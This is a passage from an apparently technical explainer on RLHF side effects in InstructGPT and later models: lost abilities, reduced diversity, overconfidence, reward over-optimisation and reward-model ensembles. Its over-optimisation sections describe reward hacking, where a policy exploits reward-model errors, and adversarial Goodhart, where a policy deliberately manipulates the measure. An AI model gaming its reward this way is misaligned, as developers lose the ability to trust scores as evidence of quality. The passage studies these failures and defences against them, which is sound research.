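Plain PPO's losses are harder to explain this way. Even with worked examples, it scores 7 points below GPT-3 on DROP, 13 on translation and 18 on SQuADv2. These losses probably arose during PPO. In a longer training run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model that included pretraining text, the policy initially scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, then fell slightly below it as training continued.

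### Why a stronger KL penalty did not repair the losses

Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without pretraining text, measuring drift from the original GPT-3 and raising the coefficient as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. At that setting, a response that scores one unit higher should become only $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ times as likely, and the reward dropped sharply.

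The KL penalty covers only responses to customers' prompts, which limits how well it can protect other abilities. Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising $a$ improves answers to customers but damages reading comprehension, while $b$ affects only reading comprehension. The penalty can protect reading comprehension only by limiting the increase in $a$, which also limits the improvement in answers. It has no effect on $b$, because changing $b$ doesn't alter any response to a customer. How well the model predicts pretraining text depends on both parameters, so training on that text can adjust $b$ to undo the damage without changing $a$. A real network has billions of parameters with overlapping effects, so the repair is incomplete.

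Later experiments found the same pattern in other models, even without PPO. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) mainly trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with a simpler method. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those before repeating the process. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common sense improved at first and then declined.

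Their best remedy required no further training. They averaged the parameters from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Choosing $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 trades reward against retained ability. At nearly every level of reward, averaging preserved more ability than stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters or training only a small set of added parameters. It also did much better than KL penalties in PPO. Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, probably because the added text amounted to only about 0.03% of the original training data and may have contained little that exercised those two abilities.

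The findings of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) in *RL's Razor* seem to contradict InstructGPT's results. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and found that reinforcement learning preserved its other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever method they used, and 71% for language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it reinforces responses that the model already gives, which tends to lead to a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers designed its examples to minimise the divergence.

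In InstructGPT, by contrast, plain PPO lost 7.0 points on the few-shot average, while supervised fine-tuning lost only 0.5. The type of reward may account for the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success or failure, so a correct answer left nothing more to gain, whereas a learned score can nearly always go higher, so training can keep moving the policy away from the original model. The failure of the 2.0 coefficient is harder to reconcile with their finding, since such a strong penalty should have kept the divergence on customers' prompts small. However, their measure takes the two distributions in the opposite order from OpenAI's, which puts more weight on responses that the original model gave and the new one no longer gives.

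### Less varied answers

OpenAI's human evaluation was poorly suited to detecting a loss of variety, because a labeller who sees one good response can't tell whether the model would give it every time. But users did notice, and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions their well-known complaint that OpenAI's ChatGPT seemed able to produce only a handful of jokes.

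Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how PPO affects the variety of a model's summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the standard pipeline, then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the model before and after PPO. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although how often they contradicted each other hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Variety across posts stayed as high or rose when the reward model was used only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, so the reward model alone didn't cause this second effect.

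PPO also had benefits. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's on both familiar and new kinds of input. The PPO model's lead was larger on the most unfamiliar test, which used instructions with several steps. The researchers also checked whether PPO reduced variety in instruction-following, which is closer to InstructGPT's use, and found no meaningful difference. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, so this is weak evidence that PPO preserved variety.

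Raising the KL coefficient made summaries of the same post worse and even less varied. This is surprising because a very strong penalty should keep the policy close to the reference policy, which was more varied. Kirk and colleagues leave open what caused the loss of variety. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that only the KL penalty in the objective favours variety, so the objective itself is one likely cause.

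Newer measurements show that supervised fine-tuning can do more damage than the stages after it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 published versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning on mostly checkable answers. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

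| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The full Think and Instruct pipelines ended with almost the same amount of variety, but lost it at different stages. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept their variety, but solved only 50–61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. None of these models used PPO with a learned reward model, so we can't tell from them how much variety InstructGPT lost at each stage. However, the results show that replacing PPO is not enough to prevent the loss.

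Varied wording can hide the narrowing. On story-writing prompts, Think used a wider range of words and phrases than the pretrained model, but its stories were much more similar to one another in meaning. A language model judging the quality of individual stories preferred Think's to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

Some loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers are varied too. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The remaining share was 57–64% for maths and 83% for instructions with checkable constraints. Narrowing among correct answers also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to school maths problems raised the pretrained model's accuracy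 by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time.

### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, since next-token prediction penalises misplaced confidence. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report made the loss of calibration after RLHF widely known, and later studies found it in other models. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

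The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty shows how both can happen. Suppose a calibrated reference policy answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.1 higher than B. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, this gap again multiplies the odds of A by 148, so the ideal policy answers A 99.7% of the time. Over many such questions, accuracy rises from 58% ($0.7^2+0.3^2$) to 70%, but the same sharpening that removes variety also leaves the model's confidence almost 30 points too high.

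Repeated training on demonstrations also seems to make a model more certain, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. In the bias tests, where neither sentence is correct, the SFT model was more certain of its choices than plain PPO was. Its average entropy on the sentences about men and women was 0.503 bits, compared with 0.618 for PPO and 0.735 for GPT-3. Adding pretraining text to PPO, as InstructGPT does, raised the entropy to 0.737. These tests don't measure calibration, but they suggest that adding pretraining text may counter the increase in certainty as well as the alignment tax.

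Other explanations concern what people and tests reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that human raters prefer a model that tries to help over one that expresses uncertainty. InstructGPT is partial counter-evidence, since its labellers rewarded caution and it often hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. But a model can hedge in nearly every answer and still be poorly calibrated, assigning far too much probability to its first choice.

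*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer is presented as a user's. The paper uses this bias to reduce overconfidence without retraining.

Changing the reward is harder. The *Trilemma* paper argues that a strong enough KL penalty can limit the loss if the reference policy is calibrated. InstructGPT's penalty was weak, and its reference policy had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting from the reward the gap between the model's confidence $\hat p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As the paper acknowledges, this requires knowing the correct answer, which is rarely possible for open-ended requests.

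The proposed penalty also has a mathematical flaw. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-\hat p)+0.3\hat p=0.7-0.4\hat p$$

which is smallest when the model claims to be 100% certain. The penalty would therefore encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Squaring the gap fixes this, because the expected penalty is then smallest at exactly 70%.

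Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after alignment requires no new reward. Lin and colleagues had used this method to counter the loss of abilities, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied it to calibration in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Some of the averaged models recovered much of the lost calibration and were more accurate than either original.

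## Over-optimisation: when a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy's score can rise while its answers get worse by people's standards. Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and the standard it approximates the gold reward. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward so high that the gold reward levels off or falls.

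This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### A case with three responses

One mistake by the reward model can be enough. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

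| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| B, a useless answer | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |
| C, a harmful answer that the reward model overrates | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, gives the results below. A lower $\beta$ means more optimisation:

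| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 2.66 | −1.49 | 5.36 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, as the developer wants. C grows faster than A throughout, but it starts out so rare that this has little effect early on. The mean true value peaks at about 0.79, when $\beta$ is near 0.75, and C becomes more likely than A once $\beta$ drops below about 0.31. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the ideal policy would almost always give C. The proxy reward rises the whole time, so a developer watching only that number would think the model was steadily improving. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial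 Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes the general point that this kind of exponential reweighting can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

The developer would not have caught the problem with the usual accuracy test either. The reward model correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different responses from the reference policy, because C almost never appears in them. It correctly ranks only 0.2% of such pairs from the policy trained with $\beta=0.25$.

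### Overfitting and reward hacking

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on fresh data of the same kind. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on a second pass through the comparisons. Over-optimisation can happen without overfitting. The reward model in the example is nearly perfect on fresh pairs from the reference policy, but it fails because training the policy changes which responses it has to score.

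Reward hacking is scoring highly by exploiting an error in the reward, whereas over-optimisation is a fall in the gold reward as training continues. The two often occur together, but they needn't start at the same time. With $\beta=1$, the policy in the example already gives C about ten times as often as before training, even though its mean true value has gone up.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for such cases by comparing a small model's answers to the same prompts at successive points in training. With PPO and no KL penalty, 37 of 256 changes (14%) raised the reward model's score but lowered an AI judge's rating. Chance could explain many of these 37 cases, because the opposite change, a lower score with a better rating, was nearly as common (30 cases). In another 27 cases, both the score and the rating fell. Abahana classes these as collapse, since a policy that is losing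 reward isn't exploiting the reward model. In 3 of the study's 12 settings, average scores showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did.

### What human labellers saw

The most direct evidence comes from the summarisation project that preceded InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation they fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

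The researchers published samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from its starting point. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The others still convey the rough gist of each post, but they follow much the same template whatever the post was about. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, and most samples end by begging for help. The reward model may have favoured such pleas. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that did not ask for advice, a later reward model of the same size scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time.

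The policies behind Stiennon and colleagues' main results had drifted much less, by 14 and 18 nats. Over-optimisation also occurred with ROUGE, which is not a learned reward. When the team drew up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they chose with a reward model.

Every point on a curve like this requires many human judgements. Lambert describes a method from researchers at Anthropic that needs fewer. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used the second to score a policy trained against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's. This method can't detect errors that both models share, such as a preference for long answers that is present throughout the comparisons.

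### Replacing the labellers with a larger reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, so they could take as many measurements as they needed. They treated this model as the gold standard and used InstructGPT's prompts and demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

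They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still changes the distribution of responses, and a short calculation gives the KL divergence. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share that a response beats. Choosing the best of $n$ makes a response at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

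This comes to 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. The formula assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is in general an upper bound on the divergence. In the three-response example, where most draws are repeats, best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 3.9 nats instead of 5.9.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward $R$, counted from zero at the initial policy:

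$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

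| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $d=\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | Twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e\approx2.7$ times the peak distance |

In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha=1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats but raises the gold reward there only from 1.36 to 1.79. With a somewhat better reward model, the policy could therefore move much further from its starting point before the gold reward began to fall, but the best policy would be only moderately better.

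Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they ran an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. The team also never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so a developer can't use these laws to calculate the gold reward from the proxy reward.

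### What moved the peak

Over-optimisation decreased smoothly as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily with size. All the reward models improved the policy at about the same rate at first, but the gold reward took longer to decline with the larger ones.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 and left the policy's gold reward unchanged, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave a much better policy. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues mention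 that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results, so it may be a quirk of their set-up.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's mistakes faster. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. This is reassuring for InstructGPT, whose largest policy was far bigger than its reward model, but the experiment covers only two policy sizes, both far below InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters.

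PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, such as choosing different synonyms, and those changes still add to the divergence. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. They looked much more alike when compared by how far they had raised the proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human labellers rated the two kinds of policy about equally at equal proxy reward, even though the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

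A result from Gao and colleagues casts doubt on InstructGPT's use of a KL penalty. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, and stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward. In the three-response example, too, a high $\beta$ protects the policy only by keeping it close to where it began. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, but they warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert disagrees with them, writing that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence. If Gao and colleagues are right, choosing when to stop training matters more than choosing how to penalise divergence.

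### Four ways for a measure to fail

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random error. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, the responses with the highest proxy reward are partly good and partly lucky. When both quantities follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected gold reward $G$ of a response with proxy reward $\hat r$ and noise $Z$ is

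$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid\hat r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat r$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings two-thirds of a point of gold reward. Because this is always an increase, noise of this kind can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons. The reward model may then score an extremely long answer higher still, even though the extra length no longer helps. Response C is an example. The team links this effect to the $\beta$ in their formulas, which would explain why $\beta$ shrinks as reward models grow and generalise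 better. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses should help with this part of the problem, but not with random error.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like random error. The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they caution that their laws may break down for models that can.

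### How far the synthetic results carry over

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less orderly. These are the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
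| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the proxy scored a tornado higher. The gold model also scored a wrong answer, the pothole, above the sponge, so a policy that fully maximised the gold reward would still get this riddle wrong.

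The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data, but not the further gap between labels and what people want. Real labellers also disagree and make mistakes, while the gold model always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share blind spots, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. The team saw similar curves in one other setting, a system that answers questions by searching the web. The general shape of the curves has good support, including from human judges, but the formulas are not a reliable way to estimate where InstructGPT's own peak lies.

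The pattern also appears in much newer models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies using an alternative to PPO, with language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. Their 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before choosing between two stories, agreed with the gold model on 83% of human-written pairs after training, up from 60% before. The trained judge produced a better policy than the untrained one for a while, but lost that advantage when training went on too long. Its policy climbed to a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale used in chess, then dropped to 501, by which point the untrained judge's policy was at 542.

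### When no KL penalty is strong enough

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from reward-model errors by keeping the policy near responses that the reward model scores reliably. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that its success depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$, as with earthquakes or stock-market losses. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

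Suppose that a policy behaves like the reference policy except that it produces responses with errors above some threshold $t$ more often, with a total probability of $1/t$. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 1, since the policy collects at least $t$ with probability $1/t$. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL cost if the original probability was $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 |
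|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 nats | 500 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that targets more extreme responses needs less KL divergence to raise the average proxy reward by a given amount, and the divergence needed approaches zero. With normal errors, it grows instead. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the heavy-tailed case some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference policy, a failure the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. Raising the KL coefficient doesn't rule them out, because their KL penalty is still close to zero.

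By contrast, over-optimisation does not occur if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then lets the true value grow without limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore doesn't seem to threaten reward models like these, although the search covered a tiny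 fraction of possible texts. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that PPO would find them.

If errors are light-tailed, they don't by themselves explain why the gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors aren't independent of the true value, and that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. Response C fits this pattern, with the largest error and the lowest value of the three.

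Weaker conditions than independence don't help much. One might hope that it would be enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores everything perfectly except for middling responses, those between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. A proxy reward above 5 is then more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a middling response with a lucky error as from an excellent one. However high the threshold, selecting on the proxy mostly finds middling responses. (The paper puts the limit of the average true value at 0. It works out at 1, but the point stands.)

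### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delay over-optimisation, but they had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

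The reasoning treats optimisation as picking a winner from a crowd. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats lets the policy choose among roughly $e^K$ responses, which gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But the developer only has information about responses that appear in the comparisons, of which there are at most $2M$. If a fraction $p$ of all responses would make sense as answers to a given prompt, the full bound is

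$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. By their analysis, collecting more labels helps little. Even with $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%.

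They tested the role of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results were similar when they applied the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula directly to a large sample of responses instead of using best-of-n.

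The square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. The larger proxies favour the square root. The design also confounds the number of comparisons with the number of prompts. Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may have come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

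The theory also sets an upper limit on the gold reward but does not predict that it will fall. The proof that a policy can get near this limit uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given all the information in the comparisons. A policy optimised against this proxy receives, on average, the gold reward that the proxy predicts, so extra optimisation at worst has no benefit. An ideal proxy with no information about responses like C would score them as average, whereas a real one gave C a 3. The decline that Stiennon and Gao measured therefore comes from reward models that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses, not just from a shortage of comparisons.

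For the same reason, the advice on KL budgets is hard to apply to PPO. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, so $\ln M$ is about 11 nats. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, $\ln(pM)$ is about 4, and nobody knows the right value of $p$ for real prompts. Their policies drifted 14 and 18 nats and still wrote summaries that labellers liked, probably because much of the divergence under PPO comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Aouad and colleagues tested neither human preferences nor a trained policy, and they located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer with real users can only estimate by asking people.

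## Methods for limiting over-optimisation

A reward model gives each response a single number, so a well-supported score of 3 looks the same as an unreliable one, and PPO pushes the policy towards both. One way to tell them apart is to train several reward models and check whether their scores agree.

### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. The team tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

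$$R=\bar R-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Suppose that one of the five models badly overrates a poor answer:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Overrated answer | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The mean still ranks the overrated answer above the good one, but the two cautious rules reverse that order. If all five models had given the poor answer a 4, no rule would have helped.

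The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Coste and colleagues used 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. The final gold reward was about 30% higher for ensembles than for single models on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. Over-optimisation did not occur with the cautious rules, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy.

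With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

All five models had started from the same pretrained model, which matters. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out data varied little within each group, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

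Reward models from the same pretraining run shared errors. When one model ranked a response highest, the others also scored it too highly, and this was true of larger models too. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, though few developers can afford to pretrain five models. The result also weakens Anthropic's test, in which a second reward model checks a policy trained against the first. Both reward models had the same pretraining, so the test may have understated over-optimisation.

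Scores from different reward models may not be directly comparable, because training on comparisons determines only the gaps between a model's scores for the same prompt. One model might score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than another model does, in which case the lowest score would always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all the models' scores towards a common zero. Even so, they found that taking the lowest score worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

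An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it, so no ensemble removed the errors that all its members had learned. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Ensembles also require a lot of compute, because every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that require less, one with several output layers on a shared network and one with small sets of added parameters (LoRA). The LoRA design resisted reward hacking better. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with one model. WARM outperformed ensembles in earlier work, but the researchers had applied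 it only to models with the same pretraining, the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues found least diverse.

A Bayesian reward model estimates uncertainty within one network. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the score as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k\theta_k\,\Phi_k$$

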